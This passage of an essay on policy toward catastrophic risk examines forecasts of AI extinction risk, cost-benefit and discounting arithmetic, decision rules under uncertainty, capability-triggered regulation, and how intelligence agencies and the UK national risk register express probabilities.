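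We can partly judge a forecast by testing its steps instead of the whole. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had named a finding that would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, although Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI extinction. METR now assesses whether particular models could cause a catastrophe. Such evidence can justify a decision about this year's models, but nobody has a tested way to turn it into a probability for 2100.

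The XPT results support Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim about skill, since short-run accuracy did not show whose extinction forecasts to believe. They also wrote that anyone who did trust these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because subject experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The results count against this secondary claim, since a year later the two groups had tied overall and the experts had done better on AI.

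Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. If most forecasters share a bias, averaging their forecasts won't remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible biases in the other direction because they say whoever wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That may be a sound political principle, but it doesn't help estimate the risk. The bias the XPT measured was that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, which doesn't necessarily mean they underestimated its danger.

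They also argue that scoring inflates forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for forecasting zero is unlimited if the event then happens, so they say an unsure forecaster should report the top of her range. In a footnote, they more accurately say she should report the mean. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the mean is about 0.5%, which is half the high figure and 50 times the low one. This is also the right number for her to act on, and it is misleading only if a reader takes it for the risk she thinks most likely.

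The least statistical part of the argument concerns legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government that banned companies from releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would have to explain to those who lose by the ban why they should accept the loss. Telling them that the median expert said 3% does not give them a reason if the expert can't explain the estimate. Numbers can also mislead the officials who use them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

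The usual reply is that governments rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. A government that turns down a $1 billion precaution certain to prevent a $1 trillion loss is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 0.1%, and nobody can challenge that figure unless someone writes it down. Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem, because people understand the words differently. Alexander points out that a space agency would plan differently for a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2050, and that "unlikely" covers both. He adds that a probability isn't meant to show how much evidence supports it, so readers have to ask about that separately. Khan's remark shows that people also react differently to the same number, but stating it at least let others see what she had assumed and disagree.

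Readers who commented on the essay objected that Narayanan and Kapoor make their own forecast about AI risk when they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That forecast has no reference class, tested theory or track record. If the uncertainty is as deep as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, it undermines confidence that inaction is safe as much as confidence in a ban. They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why the same policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. A ban on large training runs does badly if the risk is negligible, but so does having no way to stop a dangerous model if the risk is 10%.

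Another reader noted, as Narayanan and Kapoor had not, that an extinction probability for AI already includes the forecaster's guess about what companies and governments will do. Similarly, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero if astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid on course for Earth, but someone would still need to pay for the deflection. The forecaster's guess is also hard to remove from the AI estimate, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Forecasts of what a particular policy would change, like those in the Covid exercise, are closer to what a minister needs.

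Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a burdensome restriction supported only by the median answer in a survey, and much weaker against precautions that officials can defend with evidence about particular systems. For example, a law could require stronger security once a model passes a specified test of its ability to copy itself or break into computers. Officials planning for such a law would need a forecast of when models will pass the test. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such forecasts legitimate because forecasters can build a track record that others can check.

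## Turning probabilities into policy choices

A law that tightens security when a test finds dangerous capabilities in an AI model is worth having if it reduces the risk by enough to justify its cost. That reduction depends on both the size of the risk and the share of it the law removes. Suppose astronomers could eliminate a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by asteroid, while an AI law would remove one part in 100,000 of a 3% risk of extinction. The asteroid programme would lower the chance of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points and the AI law by 0.00003, so the asteroid programme would do over three times as much good even though the asteroid risk is 30,000 times smaller.

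An official deciding whether to adopt a policy needs to know the chance of catastrophe with and without it, and its cost. Most surveys of catastrophic risk give only the chance without the policy.

### What removing 1% of the risk is worth

American regulators put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million, and the example below uses $13 million.

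Take a programme that removes 1% of the risk that AI kills everyone, and count only the 330 million or so people who live in the United States. Its value is

330 million × $13 million × risk × 1%.

The first two numbers multiply to $4.29 quadrillion. The table covers three possible budgets, using the XPT's two median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 and a sceptic's estimate of one in a million.

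| Risk without the programme | Value of removing 1% of it | $40 million budget | $100 billion budget | $1 trillion budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (experts) | $1.29 trillion | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $163 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| One in a million | $43 million | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A government that wants a programme to pass under all three estimates can spend up to $43 million, which would pay for a research centre but not much more. For anything larger, it has to estimate the risk, though often only roughly. A $10 billion programme breaks even at a risk of 1 in 4,290 (about 0.023%), so an official who is confident that the risk is higher than that can approve it without choosing between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

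An official who can't choose between the estimates should weight each by how likely it is to be right and take the mean. Someone who gives the experts' figure a 10% chance of being right and the sceptic's 90% should act on a risk of 0.3%, which makes the programme worth $129 billion. Nearly all of that value comes from the estimate the official thinks is probably wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but the weight on the highest estimate therefore needs more scrutiny than anything else in the calculation.

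The assumption that the programme removes 1% of the risk deserves as much doubt as the estimate of the risk itself. If the programme removes only 0.01% of a 3% risk, it is worth $13 billion instead of $1.29 trillion. Advocates of a programme tend to argue about the size of the risk, for which they can cite surveys, and say little about how much of it the programme would remove.

The $13 million also comes from people's choices about small risks, so it doesn't apply to large ones. By this method, removing 1% of a 3% risk is worth $3,900 a person, which is believable. Removing the whole risk would be worth $390,000 a person, which is more than most people could pay.

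### Two economic cases for spending more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They recommend that governments fund every measure that passes this test, and also spend whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on a common argument from longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. According to that argument, the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, because so many people could live in the future.

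For example, a $400 billion package of measures that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would easily pass a cost-benefit test, since the reduction is worth $4.3 trillion to Americans alive today.

Some longtermists reply that the argument doesn't require extreme sacrifice. A government can give future people some weight without making it unlimited, and many moral views hold that it would be especially bad for one generation to end everything that earlier ones built. That may be right as philosophy, but a treasury can't use it to calculate how much to spend. It can use the cost-benefit test for that, and citizens who reject longtermism can accept the test.

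The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, depending on how effective the spending is. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

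One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, or $3 trillion over a decade. If each life is valued at $13 million and the risk is 3%, spending that much over a decade has to remove 2.3% of the risk to pay for itself. If the risk is 0.38%, the spending has to remove 18% of it. If the risk is one in a million, the spending can't pay for itself, because removing the entire risk would be worth only $4.3 billion. Jones's conclusion therefore holds only if the risk is substantial and there are projects that would reduce it noticeably. Nobody has shown that safety research could absorb $300 billion a year and still have that effect.

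To support his case, Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. The comparison shows that a rich country can bear such a cost, but it is weaker evidence that the cost was justified. Four per cent of GDP in 2020 was about $850 billion, and 0.3% of the population is about a million people. If the lost output saved all of them, it cost under $900,000 a life, well below official valuations of a life, but if it saved only a tenth, it cost nearly $9 million a life. People also stayed at home because they could see others dying, and no such evidence yet exists for AI.

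A country that restricts AI forgoes some economic growth, a cost that doesn't appear in any budget. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for unusually fast growth from AI. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension of that paper for non-economists, adds the possibility that the economy would also grow without advanced AI. It finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risk, because the country would lose only the difference between growth with AI and growth without it. The extension also allows for a pause to work on safety, which would postpone the gains rather than forfeit them.

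### What timing and discounting change

The $1.29 trillion figure gives equal weight to a death in 2076 and a death tomorrow. Official appraisals give less weight to later benefits, dividing a benefit that arrives t years from now by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate.

Britain publishes the reasoning behind its discount rate. According to HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued in February, the standard rate was 3.5% a year, made up of 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people will probably be richer later and need the money less, and 1% for "catastrophic risk". The rate for effects on health and life was 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise. Both rates were set to fall after 30 years to reflect uncertainty about the distant future.

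The Treasury has since changed its standard discount rate to 3%, and recorded the change on 28 October 2026 in the update notes to *The Green Book*, its main appraisal manual. The change followed an independent review by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom. Ministers accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

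*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) also recommended a special discount rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which pay off mainly when society is in serious trouble. Its examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Officials should check that the Treasury will allow this rate before relying on it.

The next table applies these British rates to the American example, on the assumption that the programme prevents a catastrophe 50 years from now.

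| Discount rates | Share of value left after 50 years | 3% risk | 0.38% risk | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, February 2026 | 20% | $254 billion | $32 billion | $8.5 million |
| Health and life, February 2026 | 50% | $638 billion | $81 billion | $21 million |
| Standard, recommended by the review | 25% | $324 billion | $41 billion | $11 million |
| Social insurance, recommended by the review | 52% | $675 billion | $85 billion | $22 million |

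The $1 trillion budget now fails at every estimate of the risk, the $100 billion budget passes only at 3%, and the $40 million budget no longer passes at one in a million. Discounting changes the value by a factor of two to five. Choosing between risk estimates of 3% and 0.38% changes it by a factor of eight, and using the sceptic's estimate changes it by a factor of thousands, so officials gain more from examining the risk than from arguing about the discount rate.

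The discount rate also has to match what is being discounted. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate and instead let the money value of health rise over time, with 2% a year as an acceptable default. If the $13 million grows at that pace, preventing a death in 2076 would count for 68% as much as preventing one today under their standard rates, instead of 25%. Under their social insurance rates, it would count for 141% as much.

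When a programme takes effect can matter as much as the discount rate. In LEAP's rapid-progress scenario, the median expert expected half of the century's risk of an AI catastrophe to come before 2050, so a treaty that takes effect in 2050 could remove at most the other half.

### Catastrophe inside the discount rate

Official appraisals already contain an allowance for catastrophe. The best-known example is in the *Stern Review*, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern saw no good reason to value future people less than present ones, except that they might never exist. He allowed for that possibility with a discount of 0.1% a year, which he thought was generous.

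If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100 = 90.5%, so the chance of extinction is 9.5%. At the Treasury's figure of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century is 0.99^100 = 36.6%, so the chance of catastrophe is 63%.

The Treasury's allowance covers much more than extinction, so it doesn't mean the Treasury believes Britain has a 63% chance of destruction. It includes natural disasters that disrupt a project and a premium for the tendency of projects to bring the least benefit when incomes are low. It has also included changes in political priorities, society and technology that could make a project pointless, such as a town emptying after a railway is built for it. Freeman and Groom complain that the allowance mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities", so nobody can work out how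 much of the 1% was for extinction.

Stern's figure is a genuine but rough estimate of extinction risk, and it is higher than most forecasts. In the XPT, the median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, or about 0.013% and 0.08% a year. An economist who replaced Stern's assumption with either forecast would therefore discount the future slightly less than he did.

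Raising the discount rate to allow for the risk of catastrophe works badly for projects meant to prevent that catastrophe. A higher chance of national ruin lowers the expected benefit of a bridge, so a higher rate makes sense there. The same risk should make a vaccine stockpile more attractive, but the higher rate makes it look less attractive.

Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but justify it differently, purely as a risk premium that reduces the value of benefits that come mostly in good times. Projects whose benefits come in bad times get a premium of −0.5%, because money is worth more to people who have less of it. By their measure, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose income has halved. They also subtract 0.5% from the underlying rate for all projects to allow for rare economic disasters.

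This approach works well for a severe pandemic, because most people would survive but be poorer, so money would be worth more to them. It works poorly for extinction, because nobody would be left to value the money. For irreversible losses such as extinction, Freeman and Groom suggest real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open.

### A forecast that includes the policy

Forecasters can estimate the effect of a policy directly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts answered for the world as it was, for a world in which an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems, and for that same AI scenario with safeguards. The safeguards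 were compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and protections on the AI models.

| Situation | Median expert's chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| More capable AI | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| More capable AI, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

Unlike the XPT's answers, these let a health department compare the benefit of the safeguards with the cost of screening orders. The safeguards remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds to the annual risk of an epidemic. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, this prevents 1,100 expected deaths a year, worth $14 billion at $13 million each. The true figure could be much higher because some epidemics would kill millions, though a government that counts only its own citizens would count a smaller benefit.

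The study also found that its second case had already occurred. The median expert had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the organisation SecureBio ran the test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched them. The 1.5% estimate therefore already applied, and officials who read it as a warning about the next decade were misreading it.

The forecasts are still opinions about a kind of event that has almost no history, and the experts could not test how well the safeguards would work. For example, a determined group might order its material from a company that ignores the rules. Comparing the median forecasts with and without a policy can also mislead. Suppose three experts think a policy would cut a risk from 1% to 0.5%, from 2% to 1.9%, and from 10% to 4%. The median risk falls from 2% to 1.9%, a cut of only 0.1 percentage points, but the median of their individual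 cuts is 0.5 points. A government that commissions a study like this should ask each expert how much the policy would change the risk and report the median answer.

The OECD's *The COVID‑19 pandemic could have lingering impacts on population health* recommends spending almost $6 per person each year, adjusted for price differences between countries, on preparing for pandemics. For the United States, that is about $2 billion a year, which would pay for itself if it prevented around 150 expected deaths. A government can justify this spending without any forecast about AI.

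### Rules for officials who don't trust the numbers

The cost-benefit test requires a probability, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt most available estimates for human extinction from AI. Several other decision rules depend less on these estimates.

Governments adopted a mild form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to that, but it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective. The strong form would prohibit an activity until its developers prove it safe. This gives a clear answer and makes sense for a technology with small benefits and possibly fatal effects. It is harder to apply to AI because a ban also has dangers, such as the deaths that AI-assisted medicine would have prevented,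 and nobody can prove that these dangers are small either.

Policy makers can also look for an option that does tolerably well whichever estimate is right. Suppose a government can do nothing, spend $10 billion to remove 0.5% of the risk, or spend $400 billion to remove 1%. The table shows the net benefit of each option in billions of dollars, without discounting.

| Option | 3% risk | 0.38% risk | One in a million |
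|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spend $10 billion | 634 | 72 | −10 |
| Spend $400 billion | 887 | −237 | −400 |

An official who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should choose the cheap programme. At worst, if the risk is 3%, it forgoes $253 billion compared with the expensive programme. Doing nothing could forgo $887 billion, and the expensive programme could waste $400 billion. Someone who is sure that the risk is either 3% or 0.38% should prefer the expensive programme only if 3% is more than 55% likely to be right.

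Probabilities still enter this method when someone decides which estimates to include. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended with a median estimate of 20%. If the table had a column for that figure, the cheap programme's largest regret would be $3.9 trillion, and the expensive one would be the better choice under this method. Whoever chooses the estimates can decide the result, so the list should be public.

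### Acting when a threshold is crossed

Governments can also decide now what they will do if a test produces a specified result. Freeman and Groom recommend a modest version of this for the discount rate, which the Treasury would review every five years, or sooner if the inflation-adjusted yield on government bonds stayed below zero for a sustained period. For AI, the trigger might be a test showing that a model can help with a biological weapon. People who disagree about how likely that result is can still agree on the response, and nobody pays for the response if the danger never comes.

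The threshold has to leave time to act. Suppose a regulator thinks AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 160 hours, and new safeguards take six months to install. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6) = 3.2 in that time, so the regulator has to act at about 50 hours. If it doubles every seven months, acting at 88 hours is soon enough. The threshold also needs a margin for measurement error. If the true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, as a reanalysis of METR's data suggested, the regulator in the faster case has to act when the measured horizon is about 22 hours.

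A regulator who waits to observe the dangerous ability will therefore be late, so acting in time again depends on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

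Acting on expected abilities was sensible, because precautions that start after research has accelerated may never catch up. But it left the decision to Anthropic's judgement. The company could have declared the threshold met months earlier or later by changing its forecast, and outsiders could not have shown that either date was wrong. A law that relies on expected abilities should therefore specify an outside forecaster, a probability such as "a 25% chance within a year", and what happens when the forecast reaches it. The percentage should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Extra security can start at a low probability, because it is useful even if the forecast is wrong, while a ban on releasing a model needs a higher one.

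### Paying for better information first

Before spending $400 billion, a government can estimate the value of knowing the risk more accurately. Suppose an official thinks the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.38%, and has the same three options as before. Without more information, the cheap programme is best, with an expected benefit of $352 billion. If a perfect study revealed the true risk first, the official would choose the expensive programme at 3% and the cheap one at 0.38%, for an average benefit of $479 billion. The study would therefore be worth up to $127 billion, the difference between the two figures.

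No such study exists, and the adversarial collaboration found no question likely to settle much of the disagreement before 2030. Research with a 5% chance of revealing the truth would be worth about $6 billion in this example, still far more than any government has paid for a forecast. Research on whether the programme works may be a better use of money, because a trial of DNA screening or a test of an AI safeguard can give an answer within a year.

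Information has no value if it can't change the decision, and waiting for it prolongs exposure to the risk. If the risk is 3% and falls evenly over 74 years, a one-year delay exposes the country to a 0.04% chance of extinction, and a programme that removes 1% of the risk loses about $17 billion of its value. The loss is much larger if the danger comes early. A government can sometimes avoid choosing between waiting and acting by paying for the ability to act quickly. For example, employing inspectors who can verify a limit on large training runs costs little compared with imposing the limit, and a government without them couldn't enforce a limit if it later wanted one.

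### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A critic may object that this reasoning lets anyone justify any project by describing a large enough disaster. Suppose that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity survives. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, worth $130 billion at $13 million each. No government can tell whether a project has such a small effect, so any lobbyist with an imaginative story could claim funding ahead of hospitals that save people with near certainty. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, or Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

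Counting only people alive today removes most of the difficulty. The largest loss in the American example is then $4.29 quadrillion, so reducing the risk by one in a trillion is worth $4,290. This is a practical reason to prefer Shulman and Thornley's test to the longtermist argument they reject. Someone who believes that future people matter equally won't be satisfied with this approach, but the sum also stays finite if citizens are willing to pay only a limited amount for future people's sake.

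Some people would ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. A government that wants a cut-off should apply it to the total probability across all hazards. Applying it to each hazard separately is easy to administer but also easy to abuse. If a thousand separate hazards each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the total is about 0.1%, but a ministry that considers them one at a time would dismiss them all.

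A better reply is that when a project is said to change the risk by one in a trillion, nobody can tell whether it helps or harms. Collecting dangerous viruses to prepare for a pandemic might prevent one, but it might also cause one if a sample escapes from the laboratory. When both chances are tiny and unknown, the enormous loss counts equally for and against the project, so it gives no reason to choose either way. An official can therefore ask for evidence that the project makes a catastrophe less likely, and reject the claim if there is none, without taking a view on the value of the future.

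DNA screening can meet that demand. Its advocates can explain which step towards an attack it blocks, and officials can test whether it does by placing illegal orders themselves. The probabilities are not tiny either. The median expert in the biological study expected safeguards to lower the yearly chance of a major epidemic by about one in 90, and governments regularly pay to reduce much smaller risks, for instance in the design of aircraft and nuclear power stations. The objection is stronger against a $100 billion programme whose supporters can say only that extinction would be very bad and that the programme might help.

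## How forecasts reach governments and what they have changed

An official who has concluded that DNA screening is worth its cost still has to tell a minister how likely an attack is, usually in a line or two. Somebody often replaces the numerical probability with a word such as "unlikely" before the forecast reaches the minister.

### Words for probabilities

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about a 65% chance, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower one. When Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

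Later studies have repeatedly found that people attach different numbers to the same word for probability. In an early study, readers of intelligence reports took such words to mean lower probabilities than the analysts who wrote the reports did. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, now requires American analysts to choose from a fixed set of terms. British analysts use a similar scale, described in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

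| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
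| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales differ in places. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, and the UK term sounds more worrying.

Both scales are useless for existential risk, so anyone who reports a forecast of it has to give the number. The British scale calls both a 3% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance a "remote chance", although removing 1% of the risk was worth $1.29 trillion in the first case and $43 million in the second. The American scale has no term for a chance below 1%.

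The British guidance recommends words because numbers such as 55% can make a judgement look more precise than it is. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, pointed out that this concern had rarely been tested rigorously. In their experiments, national security professionals who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and keener to gather more information, than those who saw words. But people who had to estimate the probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers. A sensible compromise is to print the number or range beside the word every time, since few readers will look up a table at the back.

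### Probability and confidence

A probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so analysts often add a level of confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the invasion, was one of those that used confidence language without explaining it. American analysts are no longer allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their sources, how rigorously they analysed them, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

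A single confidence rating hides differences that matter to a decision. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how far new information could change it. In one experiment, each of the three affected national security professionals' decisions differently. In another, people with no national security experience could distinguish between them.

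It is easy to overlook whether an estimate is likely to change soon, which can affect what an official should do. Suppose two reports each put the chance of an attack at 30%, and a precaution is worth taking only above 50%. In the first case, nothing new is likely to emerge for years, so the official should turn the precaution down. In the second, a source will report next month, and the estimate will then be either 80% (a one-in-three chance) or 5%, so the official should wait if a month's delay is safe.

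A briefing could report the survey of quantum computing experts this way: "Experts estimate a 28 to 49% chance that by 2035 somebody will be able to break RSA-2048 encryption within 24 hours. Our confidence in this range is low because it rests on the opinions of 26 people about a machine nobody has built. Files that must stay secret beyond 2035 are already at risk if an adversary copies them today." A worse version would be: "There is a real possibility that quantum computers could threaten government communications in the coming years, and we have moderate confidence that this is likely." That version gives no date, doesn't define the threat, and uses both "real possibility" and "likely", which conflict.

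The better version is longer, but a minister can act on it and somebody can check it in 2035. It also avoids having to pick a single term from the official scales. On the American scale, 28 to 49% covers parts of both "unlikely" and "roughly even chance".

### National risk registers

Britain's main channel for forecasts of disasters is a classified government assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The government publishes a version for businesses, charities and emergency planners, most recently the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) in July. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. For each of 95 risks, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5, considering deaths, essential services,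 the economy and four other kinds of harm, and place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Experts from outside government then challenge the scores.

The likelihood scores cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for deliberate attacks, because attackers' plans change faster. Scores therefore can't be compared directly across the two groups. A pandemic is in the 5–25% band, which is about 1–6% a year, while an attack in the same band would have a chance of about 3–13% a year.

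On this scale, human extinction also could score no higher for impact than a loss of drinking water, which already has the top score. The XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, if spread evenly over the years, comes to just under 0.2% in five years, which is in the lowest likelihood band. Someone who read only the scores would rank extinction from AI below a water failure with a likelihood of 1%.

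An official document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) appears to give grounds for leaving a risk out of the classified assessment. They include too little evidence to assess the risk, and a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that it will occur in the next one to two years. The document converts that chance to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, so officials who followed the percentage would have included less likely risks, using a threshold a hundred times lower than officials who followed the odds. The evidence rule is a more serious obstacle for new technologies, since it can exclude a danger just because nobody has studied it.

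The register has changed what Britain prepares for, though not always well. For years before Covid-19, it ranked an influenza pandemic near the top. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because plans relied too heavily on one scenario. The register was right that a pandemic was likely, but planners treated its example scenario as a prediction of the pandemic that would occur. Under the 2026 edition, planners instead prepare for a "disease X" caused by an unknown pathogen, and for consequences that many disasters share.

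Most other changes in the 2026 edition also followed events. Officials added a risk of "digital resilience failure" after the global computer outage of July 2024, and used lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to revise their assessment of a national power cut. Learning from events is reasonable for power cuts, but it can't work for a disaster that nobody survives.

AI appears in the register mainly as something that worsens other risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster. The government classes AI itself as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately. The chronic category suits gradual harms such as job losses better than it suits a sudden loss of control over AI.

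### Intelligence agencies and the distant future

American intelligence agencies used to publish *Global Trends* reports, which appeared every four or five years from 1997 and looked 15 to 20 years ahead. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, by the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar, credits them with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and greater migration well in advance. The reports described broad possibilities, usually without giving odds, so their accuracy is hard to score. Their effect on policy is even harder to trace. The United States was badly prepared for a pandemic in 2020 despite repeated warnings.

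In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, as part of a plan to cut ODNI to about 1,300 staff, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). She also rejected the draft of the 2025 edition. The reason given in ODNI's fact sheet on the reorganisation is that the draft broke professional standards to promote political aims that conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities.

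ODNI's standards forbid analysts to shape their work around a political agenda, but they don't require a forecast to agree with the president's priorities, and a useful one sometimes won't. Former officials told the New York Times that the draft Global Trends report's treatment of climate change was an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the draft.

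The remaining report, the annual threat assessment, has a much shorter horizon. The edition that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March covers threats "primarily during the next year". Gabbard also told IARPA, which funded the large forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, to look for solutions to near-term problems instead of investing in long-term concepts. A future administration would need a new team and months of work to bring back *Global Trends*.

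### Forecasting markets inside government

From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence staff could trade on future events in a classified prediction market, using points instead of money. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives one official's estimate that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total.

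A 2018 study found that the US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, a reply to the study, raised the main objection. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in vague words, which made the analysts' accuracy almost impossible to measure. The study relied on readers to infer what probabilities the analysts had meant, so some of the apparent errors may have been the readers'.

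Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials about why the market and a related project had so little influence. Most officials gave several reasons, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Obstacle | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| No career incentive to use the forecasts, and no office responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision makers not interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Analysts and readers unaware of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
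| Too difficult or time-consuming to use | 8% |
| Distrust of an unfamiliar method | 8% |

The National Intelligence Council, which produces the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, took over the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided running a finished system was not a research agency's job, and its funding ran out in 2020. Some officials also thought analysts feared a public record of their mistakes, or disliked a system that gave a junior colleague's view the same weight as a senior one's.

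Most of the officials had some previous connection with forecasting projects, so they were probably readier than their colleagues to blame the bureaucracy. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, the forecaster who writes as mwstory calls such explanations self-serving. He worked on the Good Judgment Project, and he advises most organisations against copying it. Players need questions with an indisputable answer, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date, but leaders want to know how worried they should be about North Korea. A tournament also can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to ask about, and it usually costs at least a six-figure sum. He thinks tournaments are better for finding good forecasters, whom leaders can then ask for briefings. His own organisation offers such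 briefings, which is a reason for some caution, but several of the officials made a similar complaint about the questions.

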